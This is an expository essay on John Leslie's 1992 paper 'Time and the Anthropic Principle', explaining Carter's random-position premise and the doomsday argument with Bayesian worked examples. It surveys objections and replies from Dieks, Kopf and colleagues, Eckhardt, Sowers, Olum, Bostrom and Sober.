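# John Leslie's "Time and the Anthropic Principle" (1992) and the assumption that one's place in time is random

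## What did Leslie set out to defend?

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, published "Time and the Anthropic Principle" in the journal *Mind* in 1992. In it he defended an idea of Brandon Carter, the theoretical physicist who named the anthropic principle. Carter held that people who wonder how long humanity will last should reason as if their place in human history were random. Together with an elementary rule of probability, this idea leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will end sooner than we would otherwise have thought.

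Leslie first presented the paper in Leningrad in November 1990, at the plenary session of a Soviet Academy of Sciences meeting on the problem of time in cosmology. Carter's reasoning about the human future had hardly reached print by then. Carter had explored it in a 1983 lecture, but the published version, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), contains only a hint of it, in the closing discussion, where Carter remarks that the principle might bear on a man-made ecological disaster. Nick Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, that Leslie heard rumours of the idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. Carter's *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004) cites the 1992 paper for the thesis and defends it against the physicist Freeman Dyson.

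### Carter's principle

The anthropic principle began as a warning to cosmologists. Carter wrote in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) that what we can expect to observe "must be restricted by the conditions necessary ...". The principle describes an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because someone had to be in a position to observe it.

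Carter explains the logic with the example of a barn that is losing wheat. One theory is that mice are taking it, and another is that rats are. The farmer sets a trap, and the first animal caught is a mouse. This does not support the mouse theory if the trap is too small for a rat, because a mouse would then be caught first on either theory, unless mice are very rare. Similarly, finding life on the one habitable planet we have examined closely does not show that life is common, because that planet is our own, and living observers could only find themselves on a planet with life.

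Carter was first drawn to the subject by a case about time. Paul Dirac had noticed a numerical match between the age of the universe and the weakness of gravity, and inferred that gravity must weaken as the universe ages to preserve the match. Robert Dicke replied in 1961 that observers could exist only during a limited period in the universe's history. Some stars had to burn out first to make carbon and the other elements of living bodies, and others must still be burning to keep those bodies warm. In *Anthropic Prediction*, a companion paper of 1994, Leslie puts this period between roughly a hundred million and a trillion years after the Big Bang. Anyone living then would see roughly the match that Dirac saw, even if gravity never changed.

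Leslie prefers to state the anthropic principle as the tautology that every observer inhabits a time, a place and a universe that permit observers. Tautologies can still be useful. Leslie's example is that if three groups of five tigers go into a thicket and fourteen tigers come out, trivial arithmetic gives a reason to keep away, because a tiger is still inside.

The 1992 paper covers more than the human future. In its abstract, Leslie presents Carter's principle as a point about selection that doesn't involve a designing deity, give humans special importance or imply that intelligent life is common. He also discusses John Barrow and Frank Tipler, whose 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* did much to popularize the phrase "anthropic principle". Leslie denies that they are biologically ignorant and thinks they may well be right about "fine tuning", the apparent fact that small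 changes in the strengths of forces or the masses of particles would have ruled out life. In an example from the companion paper, a strong nuclear force about 1% stronger would have turned almost all carbon in stars into oxygen. Leslie concludes in the abstract that such tuning points either to God or to many universes, of which observers can see only a life-permitting one.

As *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) recounts, Barrow and Tipler's own "strong anthropic principle" also allows that the universe may need observers in order to exist. Carter never meant this, and Leslie avoids it. On his reading, our universe "must" admit observers only in the sense that we are already in it.

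Leslie treats fine tuning and doomsday together because he regards the distinction between a universe, a place and a time as partly a matter of wording. What one writer calls a universe, another may call a distant region or an earlier epoch. Reasoning that applies to our position among universes should then also apply to our position among centuries.

### From where one can be to where one should expect to be

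So far the principle only rules out positions. The random-position premise also ranks the remaining positions by likelihood, and Leslie needed to justify that extra step. He leads up to it in the companion paper with an example about black holes. They emit particles at random, so one might emit a television set or Charles Darwin, as Stephen Hawking and Werner Israel once remarked. Observers could therefore conceivably exist very soon after the Big Bang, and a gigantic universe might contain a few of them, but nobody should expect to be one. Similarly, if the universe will contain a great many technological civilisations of about our size, we should not expect ours to be among the earliest 0.1%. By the same reasoning, Leslie says, a human should not expect to be among the earliest 0.1% of all humans.

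Carter already leaned this way in 1974, when he treated the present age of the universe as the age at which observers are most likely, not just possible. He spells out the rule in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007). Dirac had treated the present as a random moment of clock time, but Carter treats our location as random with respect to population, so a century with ten billion people counts ten times as much as a century with one billion. Carter calls the opposite mistake the autocentric principle. It gives prior probability only to the position we turned out to have, so someone who reasons that way can learn nothing from being early or late.

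It is a tautology that nobody lives where nobody can live, but it doesn't follow that I should spread my expectations evenly over everyone who does live. That is a rule for assigning probabilities, and one can reject it without contradiction. Carter concedes that the autocentric view is logically admissible and objects only that it is sterile. Dicke's success against Dirac gives the rule limited support, because Dicke needed only that nearly all observers like us live while stars are burning, and almost any sensible weighting of observers would give that result. The doomsday argument, however, depends on an even weighting among humans, all of whom live at times that permit observers.

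### The premise and Bayes's rule

Let N be the total number of humans who will ever live, and let r be a person's birth rank, their number in the order of all human births. The random-position premise is then

P(r | N) = 1/N for every r from 1 to N, and 0 for any higher r.

If there will be a hundred humans in all, I should give each place in the birth order a probability of 1% before learning which is mine. Kopf, Krtouš and Page state the premise this way in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), a critique of the doomsday argument. They point out that it is fairly weak, since it treats a person's birth order as random without claiming the same of their language, genes or education. They accept it for the purposes of their paper, partly because of Leslie's defence of it in the 1992 article. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) derives the same formula from the principle of indifference, which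 assigns equal probabilities when nothing favours one possibility over another.

Many later writers discuss the premise as "self-sampling", which is Bostrom's term. In a 1990 paper that Bostrom quotes, Leslie wrote more loosely of preferring to think one's position "fairly typical rather than highly untypical".

Bayes's rule does the rest. It tells us to multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis (its probability before the evidence) by the probability the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and then to rescale the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities. With a birth rank as the evidence,

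P(N | r) = [P(N) / N] ÷ [sum of P(n) / n over all n from r upward].

Without the premise, learning my rank would merely strike out every total smaller than r and leave the relative odds among the others as they were. The premise adds the division by N, which penalises each surviving total in proportion to its size. The effect is plainest with two candidates, a small total S and a large total L, both at least as big as r:

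P(S | r) / P(L | r) = [P(S) / P(L)] × [L / S].

The update multiplies the odds in favor of the smaller total by the ratio of the larger total to the smaller. The birth rank cancels out, as long as it is no greater than either total. Bostrom illustrates Leslie's version with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans and a birth rank of about 60 billion. The ratio is a thousand, so a prior of 5% for the smaller total becomes about 98%.

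### A hat and a deadline

Leslie works two examples in *Anthropic Prediction*. In the first, a hat contains my name along with others. I think it 2% likely that the hat holds ten names and 98% likely that it holds a thousand. Someone starts drawing, and my name is among the first three out. The chance of that was 3/10 with ten names and 3/1000 with a thousand, so the posterior probability of ten names is

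(0.02 × 3/10) ÷ (0.02 × 3/10 + 0.98 × 3/1000) = 0.006 ÷ 0.00894,

or about 67%. Somebody had to come out early however many names there were. Leslie grants this, and it makes no difference: my own early draw is still a hundred times more probable from the small hat.

The second example swaps the hat for human history. Suppose that humanity will either end by the year 2100 or last for many more centuries, and that before thinking about my own position I put the chance of the early end at 1%. Population has grown so fast that roughly a tenth of all humans born so far are alive now. Leslie therefore takes the probability of finding oneself in the 1990s to be 10% if the race is short-lived, and 0.1% if it is long-lived. Then

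(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.001 ÷ 0.00199,

which is just over 50%. A risk that looked like one in a hundred has become an even bet.

Both likelihoods are round numbers, and Leslie says that 0.1% could be far too high, since the 1990s would be a much smaller fraction of the history of a race that colonised the galaxy. At 0.01%, the posterior rises to about 91%. The prior matters just as much. With Leslie's likelihoods, a prior of one in a thousand becomes about 9%, and a prior of one in a million becomes about one in ten thousand. The argument provides only a multiplier, so the prior has to come from evidence about wars, diseases, climate and other threats.

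Leslie insists that the argument only shifts an estimate one already has. He suspects that the physicist Holger Nielsen, who published a version of it in 1989, overlooked this. Leslie adds that Carter had confirmed by letter that he intended the Bayesian form.

When there are more than two candidate totals, how much the shift matters also depends on the shape of the prior. Kopf and colleagues try priors proportional to 1/N^s, up to some enormous ceiling. When s is well above 2, very large totals are already so improbable that one would expect an early end without any doomsday argument. When s is below 1, the expected total stays far above the number born so far even after the correction. The argument turns a long expected future into a short one only when s is between 1 and 2, where the change can be dramatic. For s = 1.5 and a ceiling a million times the number of humans born to date, their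 formulas give an expected total of about a thousand times that number if one only rules out totals smaller than the number already born, and about three times that number if one also assumes that one's place in time is random.

The argument also gives no date, because it is based on the number of births, and converting births into years requires a separate population forecast. It raises the probability of hypotheses in which few people are still to be born. Leslie notes that these include a human race that shrinks to a tiny size and stays there. Carter likewise allows for either a sudden catastrophe or a gentle, controlled decline in numbers.

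Leslie's own estimate shifted less than the one in the worked example. In *The end is nigh*, written for a general audience, Leslie (1996) reported that the doomsday argument had raised his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%. That multiplies the odds by about thirteen, whereas the calculation for the year 2100 multiplies them by a hundred. He gives no arithmetic for the 40% and calls even the 5% a "guesstimate". On his account, any evidence that people are working to reduce the dangers also changes the estimate.

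## How does Leslie answer the early objections?

In the 1994 companion paper, Leslie lists half a dozen common objections to the doomsday argument. He says they all fail and refers the reader to earlier publications, including the 1992 paper, for the reasons. Kopf and colleagues discuss two passages of the 1992 paper, which Leslie numbered IId and IIIa. The first covers everything we know about ourselves besides our birth rank, and the second addresses the most serious early objection, that a longer history offers more chances of being born.

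### Knowing more than one's birth rank

I know much more about myself than my place in the order of births. For example, I read English, and I have kinds of genes that have been common only in recent times. The first human could not have read English, so it seems odd to treat my birth rank as random. According to Kopf and colleagues, Leslie replies in IId that Carter is right to pick out the observer by characteristics that don't correlate with birth order. They find this plausible, and suspect that anthropic reasoning may be impossible without it.

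Put that way, the reply seems to allow ignoring evidence. For example, someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin should not estimate Tweety's chances of flying from the fact that Tweety is a bird. A reader raised this complaint in a comment on the philosopher Schwarz's blog post *Reasoning about doom*, and Schwarz agreed.

However, putting the evidence back in does not remove the doomsday shift. Suppose a billion people in all of history share the traits I know I have, and that this number is the same whether humanity ends soon or late. If I am equally likely to be any human, my chance of being one of them is a billion divided by N, the total number of humans. If N is a thousand times larger, that chance is still a thousand times smaller. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, uses the property of being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky,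 for one minute on 9 April 2002. With the totals and prior from Bostrom's illustration, he gets the same 98% without knowing his birth rank.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use all the evidence from the start. They define an imaginary reasoner, Alice, by every detail of her life and memories, including her birth rank k. The probability that such a person exists is a tiny constant if N is at least k, and zero otherwise. Given that she exists, the probability that she is "selected" from all humans is 1/N. The product of the two probabilities depends on N in the same way as before.

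So my traits matter only if they are correlated with the total over and above my rank. Kopf and colleagues give the example of someone who knows about nuclear weapons and so has some reason to think a very long history less likely. Schwarz points to evidence on the other side. If a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, we expect it to keep growing, and humanity has been growing too. Such evidence has to be considered along with the rank, and may outweigh it. Leslie's reply preserves the factor of 1/N, but it cannot show that doom is likely once all the evidence is counted.

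### Stone Age reasoners and people not yet born

A Stone Age thinker could have used the argument to conclude that humanity would soon vanish. In the companion paper, Leslie comments only that Stone Age people did not face our pollution crisis. That gives them a lower prior for an early end, but the multiplier would still have wrongly raised their estimate.

Bostrom has a better answer in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He points out that any method based on probabilities misleads some of its users. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% of them will be right, however long history lasts. Stone Age people were among the unlucky 10%. Brewer and colleagues compare them with someone born in Monaco who knows nothing about the sizes of countries. Starting from a flat prior, this person should become 75%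 confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. The calculation is correct, but the evidence happens to be unrepresentative.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, replies that a good track record is not enough. Suppose a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, picks 47. Otherwise humanity will probably flourish for ages. If a thousand times as many people would ever live in that case, the doomsday calculation raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%. Adelstein finds it absurd to expect a 47 merely because the other numbers would lead to a larger population. This is harder to answer than the Stone Age objection, because the belief looks unreasonable before anyone knows the result. Leslie allows that radically undetermined events might be an exception.

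Another objection is that future people cannot yet observe their positions in time, so we should not count ourselves as drawn from a group that includes them. Leslie's example of drawing names from a hat suggests a reply. If my name is among the first three drawn, the number of names still in the hat affects how probable that was, even though nobody has read them yet. The comparison works only if there is already a fact about how many names remain.

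In a 1999 review of Leslie's book *The End of the World*, Mark Greenberg made the related point that anyone considering the argument now is necessarily alive now. Bostrom answers that this is true but doesn't guarantee that people know what time it is. Someone who didn't know the date would have to take seriously that they might be living in any of several periods.

### The amnesia case

We have always known roughly which century we live in, so it is unclear how learning our date could change our estimates. Leslie's 1996 book discusses a case that bears on this, and Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) presents the case with a short proof.

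Suppose you are in an isolation chamber, don't know your birth rank, and think it equally likely that there will have been 10 humans in all or 1,000. Learning that your rank is above 10 would raise your probability for the larger total from 50% to 100%. Learning that it is 10 or below must therefore lower that probability, because the average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to learn each answer, has to equal your present 50%. Otherwise you could expect in advance to become more confident of the larger total, and you should already be more confident now.

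Under the random-position premise, there is a 50.5% chance that your rank is 10 or lower. If it is, the probability of the smaller total rises from 50% to about 99%.

Bostrom then argues that what matters is whether we have taken the evidence into account, not when we obtained it. People who estimated humanity's chances before hearing of the doomsday argument had not realized that their own early position was relevant, so they should now adjust their estimates to account for it.

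The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks denies that there was an omission. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), he argues that our ordinary probabilities already reflect our place in history, because we apply them knowing that we live now, a certain time before the events in question. A forecast of war within fifty years means within fifty years of today. If we forgot the date, our probabilities would change drastically, and learning it again would reverse the change. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), he calls the argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it only relates prior to posterior probabilities and doesn't supply either.

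The amnesia case therefore proves that learning of a low rank shifts the odds, but it doesn't establish what the odds were beforehand. If the amnesiac in the chamber starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the larger total, learning of a low rank brings the odds back to even. Leslie's argument requires the amnesiac to start with the estimates we ordinarily make from evidence about war, disease and so on.

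### More chances of being born

According to objection IIIa, the amnesiac should begin somewhere else. As Leslie states it, the larger the human race is over its whole history, "the more opportunities there are of being born into it". These extra opportunities would balance the smaller chance of being born early.

Dieks published a version of this objection in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992, and Leslie answered in the same issue with *Doomsday revisited* (1992). In the annotated *Preprint archive* on his website, Bostrom says he believes Dieks had the idea first, but that the original paper didn't explain it very clearly or include the calculation showing that the two effects cancel exactly. Kopf and colleagues supplied that calculation in 1994.

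Bostrom gave the underlying rule its name, the self-indication assumption (SIA). It holds that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the form needed here, the preference is proportional to their number. Take totals of 10 and 1,000 again, with even priors. SIA weights them 10 to 1,000, because the larger history has a hundred times as many places in which I might have found myself. Then I learn that my rank is 7. The probability of that rank is 1/10 in the small history and 1/1,000 in the large one, so the odds become

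(10 × 1/10) : (1,000 × 1/1,000) = 1 : 1.

The same happens with any rank from 1 to 10. A higher rank would rule out the smaller total, but no rank changes the relative odds of the totals that remain possible.

Kopf and colleagues illustrate this with two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If I pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is probably on the long road. If I then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the roads become equally likely, because each has one seventh house. But if I toss a coin to choose a road and then pick a house on it at random, learning that it is the seventh makes the short road 100 times as likely as the long one. Under IIIa, being born is like the first procedure, while Leslie's reasoning matches the second.

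Kopf and colleagues distinguish the prior probability that a human history contains N people from the prior probability that the history containing me does. They start with the first, which they regard as more basic because a theory of human histories would supply it directly. On their assumptions, one's birth rank then only rules out totals smaller than that rank. Someone who starts with the second probability still needs the doomsday correction, so Kopf and colleagues call the argument unnecessary rather than wrong.

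Leslie rejects the objection's comparison of birth to an ordinary lottery. The players in such a lottery exist whether or not they get tickets, so holding a ticket can suggest that many were handed out, but we did not exist before birth. In the 1992 passage that Kopf and colleagues quote, Leslie says that we should not picture ourselves as former "immaterial souls" who were hoping for a body. Bostrom later argued similarly that I could never have discovered that I did not exist, so my existence is unlike a result that might have been different.

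This is a good reply to anyone who believes in waiting souls, but SIA doesn't require them. It can simply be a rule for assigning probabilities, like Leslie's own premise. Leslie and his critics still disagree about whether people who might have existed should count in the same way as people who do.

### Olum's defence of SIA

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), Tufts University cosmologist Olum argues that they should. Olum imagines God tossing a coin and creating ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know the set-up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On Leslie's view, the probability of heads is 50% before you see your room number and 99% afterwards. Olum puts it at 1% before and 50% afterwards.

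He describes two experiments with ordinary volunteers to find the source of the disagreement. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and then draws ten or a thousand people at random from a very large pool. Being chosen is evidence for tails, and a low room number cancels that evidence. In the second, the experimenter guarantees you a place however the coin lands, and fills the other rooms with other people. Being chosen is then no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes heads 99% likely.

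Olum thinks God's coin toss resembles the first experiment, because everyone in it can reason in the same way. In the second experiment, you have a guarantee that most of the other subjects lack when the coin lands tails. To apply the second experiment to birth, he says, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you in particular. Leslie could answer that the first experiment needs a pool of people who exist beforehand, and that birth has no such pool. Neither experiment settles the question, because each includes something that birth lacks.

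Leslie also offered a counterexample to SIA, which Olum discusses. The astronomer Leonid Marochnik suggested that planets occur only around stars in a narrow zone of the galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms. The Sun lies close to that zone. If Marochnik had suggested this before anyone knew the Sun's position, discovering it would seem to support his theory strongly. But under SIA, a theory with planets everywhere does equally well, because its far larger number of observers exactly offsets the smaller share of them living where we do. Olum accepts this and admits that it is counterintuitive. In his view, the discovery greatly raises the probability of Marochnik's theory, but from such a low starting point that the theory becomes only as probable as its rival.

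### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom illustrates the problem with SIA using a thought experiment set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally plausible. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore already about a trillion times more likely. If one of the options were an infinite universe, SIA would make us certain of it without any observation beyond our own existence.

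The doomsday shift does not cancel the boost here, because it depends on knowing that our rank is low, and we do not know our rank among all observers in the universe.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories are equally plausible before anyone considers the number of observers. He also suggests that a theory of a very large universe may deserve a prior that is smaller in proportion to its size. We wouldn't give a dollar to a stranger who promised to repay ten million tomorrow, which suggests that we find promises less credible as they grow. Monton objects that this changes the case, because Bostrom stipulated equal priors.

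Monton agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher is unreasonable but thinks that SIA can avoid the conclusion. He uses his Lexington property to show that one can run the doomsday argument without a birth rank. If two theories agree about the number of observers in some region that includes us, being in that region is less probable on the theory with more observers overall, and this cancels the boost SIA gives that theory. In the *Preprint archive*, Bostrom replies that everyone comes from some region, so if the argument worked, all observers would have a reason to favour the smaller universe, whatever their evidence.

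Adelstein defends the presumptuous philosopher more directly. SIA can make us confident that an improbable past event led to many people, but never that a future one will, because our early birth rank cancels the effect. We often infer improbable past events from present evidence. Adelstein adds that Leslie's side has its own presumptuous philosopher. The factor of 1/N that penalises a populous future also penalises a populous past. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, a philosopher who rejects SIA would have to tell them that they are probably mistaken, since we would be so unlikely to be born this late.

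Two papers from 2026 continue the dispute. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe, but searches for other civilisations have found none. Someone who accepts SIA would therefore need some process that limits the number of observers. This is only weak evidence against SIA, because the searches have covered very little. Olum had already raised the puzzle and suggested that other factors, such as how much the early universe expanded, might matter more than the number of civilisations per galaxy.

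In the other paper, Brewer and colleagues agree with Leslie on both points. When they ask how common life is, any of M observers might have had Alice's traits, so the probability that she exists grows with M. The probability of then selecting her is 1/M, and the two factors cancel. She can infer little from her existence except that the universe probably had to produce at least one observer. When they ask how long humanity will last, they include Alice's birth rank in her definition. Only one position in history could be hers, however many people come later, so nothing cancels the 1/N.

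Dropping the selection factor removes the doomsday shift and brings back the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Brewer and colleagues keep the factor partly because they regard that conclusion as inappropriate. Their framework shows that Leslie's two positions are compatible, but it gives defenders of SIA who accept the philosopher's conclusion no new reason to change their minds.

### Two races that both exist

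In the companion paper, Leslie says one further objection particularly needs an answer. Suppose a gigantic universe contains two human races, one that ends in 2100 and one that lasts immensely longer, and that equally many people live before 2100 in each. Someone living before 2100 is then as likely to belong to one race as to the other, so their place in time seems to give them no reason to expect their race to end early.

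Leslie answers that in such a universe a human should have expected to live after 2100, in the long-lasting race. We live earlier, which suggests that the scenario is wrong. If one race has 10 members and the other 1,000, only 20 of the 1,010 humans, or about 2%, are among the first 10 of their race. If both races had only 10 members, everyone would be. Being early therefore favours a universe with two short-lived races by about 50 to 1. A defender of SIA would cancel this factor too, because the universe with the long-lasting race contains about 50 times as many people.

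Leslie's answer replaces the question of which race we belong to with the question of whether the long-lasting race exists, so it works only while that is in doubt. Olum reports that he and Leslie agree that if God creates both groups and everyone knows it, a person with a low number should think they are equally likely to belong to either group. Bostrom later made the existence of such other groups a general restriction on the argument. An early position is evidence that long-lived races are rare if we don't know what proportion of races are long-lived, but once we know the proportion, it is no further evidence about which kind of race is ours.

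## Does the argument need a real random draw?

When names are drawn from a shuffled hat, each has the same chance of coming out early, but no such shuffle determined the order in which people were born. William Eckhardt used this difference to attack Leslie in *Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument* (*Mind*, 1993). In *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, Franceschi (2009) finds two objections in Eckhardt's work, that birth ranks come in a fixed order and that many of the people in the imaginary hat may not exist yet.

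### Numbers that come in order

According to Franceschi, Eckhardt thinks the comparison with an urn fails because chance determines which ball is drawn, and any ball could have been, whereas a person's birth rank follows from their date of birth. Whoever is born next after human number 59,999,999,999 is number 60,000,000,000, and no other rank was available at that moment.

Eckhardt proposed a different model in *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday* (1997). A "consecutive token dispenser" releases numbered tokens, one a minute, and stops after either 50 (early doom) or 100 (late doom). Token 7 comes out in the seventh minute either way, so its appearance is no evidence of how many will follow.

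That is correct for someone who watches the dispenser from the start. But suppose each token is a person who wakes up without knowing their number. That person could reasonably put the chance of being number 7 at 1/50 for the short run and 1/100 for the long one, so learning that it is 7 would favour the short run by two to one. Eckhardt's model assumes that we are like the person watching, which is the point in dispute.

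Franceschi also shows that a fixed order is compatible with randomness. In his example, an urn holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls. A machine secretly picks one ball at random, then ejects balls in order from number 1 up to the one it picked, and stops. If it stops at 5, the odds that the urn holds 10 balls rather than 1,000 rise a hundredfold, even though ball 5 could only have come out after ball 4. The example doesn't show that births are random, because Franceschi built a random choice into the machine.

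The complaint about unborn people is harder to answer. Eckhardt asks how anyone selecting a random rank could "give the appropriate weight to unborn members of the population". Franceschi models this with an urn that starts with ten balls whether a coin lands heads or tails. If it lands heads, someone adds another 990 balls, but only after you have drawn. You had a 1/10 chance of drawing ball 5 either way, so drawing it doesn't change the odds that the coin landed heads.

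Franceschi sees no objective reason to choose this urn over the ordinary one, or the reverse, as a model of our situation, so he gives each a probability of one half. This even split has little support beyond the lack of a better idea. It is more useful to ask whether people who live at different times can belong to a single group from which I treat myself as drawn.

### Three emeralds, then five thousand

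Leslie's reply, *Doom and Probabilities* (1993), appears directly after Eckhardt's article in the journal. Franceschi quotes a passage from it about the "potentially much stronger objection" that the total number of humans is not yet settled. Leslie was less troubled by the lack of a random draw, and in the 1994 companion paper he dismisses in half a sentence the complaint that nobody drew our birth times from a hat.

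Leslie gives a fuller answer in his 1996 book *The End of the World*, in a passage quoted by the philosopher of science Elliott Sober in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*. Leslie says that urns are good models for many things that involve no urn. Suppose Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, and Jim has had twenty accidents while Mike has had none. We can ask how likely it is that someone drawing from an urn with one "Jim" ball and one "Mike" ball would get Jim all twenty times. Sober accepts this example but doesn't think it shows that we can treat a person's time of birth the same way. Driving exposes each man to some chance of an accident, which the urn represents, but Sober argues that no comparable process gives a person a chance of being born in one century or another.

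The emerald case meets this objection better. It appears in the same 1996 book, and Bostrom reproduces it in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Experimenters plan to give emeralds to three people in one century and five thousand in a later one. You have received an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the earlier century, three win and five thousand lose. You should therefore bet that you are in the later one, which has a probability of 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9%.

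In a companion case, the experimenters plan to raise three people of one sex and, centuries later, five thousand of the other. A woman in the experiment doesn't know which sex has the larger group. Leslie says she should be almost certain that hers does, although no random draw made her female.

Bostrom points out that counting winners is not quite enough to justify these bets. He imagines a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in red ones. A rule that listed the right answer for each prisoner by name would win every bet, but no prisoner could know which list to follow. Bostrom adds that if all the prisoners must use the same probability for "my cell is blue", 90% is the only figure that stops an outsider from arranging bets on which the group is sure to lose. None of this depends on how the prisoners came to be there. Even if they had been in their cells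 since the beginning of the universe, under laws of nature that dictated who would be where, the answer would still be 90% as long as they couldn't work out their own positions from those laws.

The emerald case shows that no physical draw is necessary and that the group can include people from different centuries, but it depends on the recipient not knowing the date. A recipient who knows the date no longer needs the odds of 5,000 to 3, and we know the date. The doomsday argument also reasons in the opposite direction, since the emerald recipient knows how many people there are in each century and infers the date, whereas the doomsday argument starts from a known date and infers how many people there will be.

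Instead of a real random draw, Leslie's supporters can appeal to what we ought to have believed if we hadn't known our birth rank, as in the amnesia case. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom sets three conditions for this imagined state: we must not know our birth rank in it, we must agree that the probabilities used in the doomsday argument would be reasonable there, and being told our rank would have to leave us knowing just what we know now.

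Bostrom tries to construct one. Suppose scientists announce that there are probably a million intelligent species much like ours. I would then have no idea of my rank among all observers. Later they find that we are alone, which returns me to my present knowledge. But I would have known throughout that I was roughly the 60 billionth human, so I would never have had to spread my expectations evenly over human history. Bostrom calls this a loose end and leaves it for those who don't already find the probabilities persuasive to resolve.

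### Counting balls until the boss returns

George Sowers revived the objection about order in *Mind* in 2002. In his example, you have two urns, one with ten balls and one with a million, and your boss wants to know how many are in one of them. You take the balls out one by one and have counted seven when your boss comes back. All you can say is that the urn contained at least seven. Sowers argues that our birth rank likewise tells us only the minimum number of humans who will ever have lived.

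Bostrom replies in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument* that the argument involves random sampling "only in a metaphorical sense". Its defenders propose a rule for assigning probabilities and do not believe that a "time-traveling quantum stork" scatters people across history. The question is whether the rule is reasonable.

Bostrom also points out that the probability of a count of seven depends on when the boss is likely to return. With ten balls, the count reaches ten and stays there until the boss arrives, so a count of exactly ten may be especially probable. By analogy, we should give extra weight to being the last human born, which is surely not what Sowers wanted. Bostrom removes this oddity by making every count up to the total equally likely. A count of seven then favours the small urn by 100,000 to one, but this requires the boss to return later, on average, when the urn is fuller. Sowers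 could answer that births don't work this way, so the urn doesn't settle the matter for either side.

Bostrom's next point is stronger. Sowers treats "my rank is *n*" as equivalent to "at least *n* people will have lived". The second follows from the first, but not the other way round, since at least one person has lived and I am not the first. If the two were equivalent, an amnesiac who learned that the human race would be enormous would have to be certain of being among its earliest members. That is plainly unreasonable for someone with no information about their rank.

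To isolate the effect of time, Bostrom describes a case much like Olum's numbered rooms. A machine tosses a coin and fills ten cells with people if it lands tails, or a hundred if it lands heads. The occupants don't learn their cell numbers until halfway through the day. If you start with even odds and then learn that you are in one of the first ten cells, the probability of tails rises to 10/11.

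Now suppose the machine creates one person a day instead, and each dies before the next appears. When someone is in cell 7, the person from cell 4 is already dead and the person who will be in cell 10 does not yet exist. The day therefore determines which cell is occupied, and Sowers thought this link made the sampling illegitimate. But a prisoner who knows neither the day nor the cell number cannot use the link, so it is hard to see why the answer should change.

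*Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), another reply in *Mind*, reduces Sowers's thought experiment to a probability model that Dieks had already proposed. If that is right, Sowers has restated an older objection without showing that a living person is not a random sample. The paper leaves the doomsday argument unresolved because Dieks's refutation is still in dispute.

### Can experience test the premise?

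Calling the sampling metaphorical doesn't explain why anyone should adopt the metaphor. Sober thinks evidence should decide whether to adopt it. He compares Leslie's premise with one from the physicist Richard Gott, who treats the present as a random moment in the lifetime of whatever we are considering. Gott's premise gives equal weight to equal stretches of time, and Leslie's gives equal weight to each birth. Births are not spread evenly through human history, so the two premises differ, and thinking of oneself as random does not settle which to use.

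Gott's version makes definite predictions. The Soviet Union was about fifty years old when he considered it in 1969. His method implies that one in forty repressive regimes of that age will last more than another 1,950 years, and Sober doubts that the share is anywhere near that high. Gott's premise also implies that older species will tend to outlast younger ones. Sober counters with the biologist Leigh Van Valen's evidence that, within a given group of organisms, the risk of extinction for a genus or family doesn't depend on its age.

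Gott's method does better with Broadway shows. Gott listed 44 shows that were running in 1993, and 38 of them had closed by the start of 2002. Sober reports a referee's count that Gott's date fell in the first half of the run for 20 of these 38 shows and in the second half for 18. Sober takes this to suggest that the assumption of a random observation time may hold for some things and fail for others.

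Sober devises a different test for Leslie's premise. If my place in a group's history is random, it should on average come sooner after its founding in a short-lived group than in a long-lived one. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. If both began at the same time and both still exist, the premise implies that the Numismatic Association will probably disappear first. Sober sees no such pattern in organisations, cities or magazines. He would expect one only if joining a group hastened its end, as if each new member started a time bomb.

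This is good evidence against a mechanism that scatters each of us evenly over the life of every group we join. But Sober's joining dates must all fall within his own lifetime, however long the organisations last, and he knows what they are. Leslie's premise concerns what to believe before taking one's position into account, and someone can accept it without expecting one person's memberships to be spread over centuries. The test therefore refutes a claim that Bostrom, at least, explicitly denies making.

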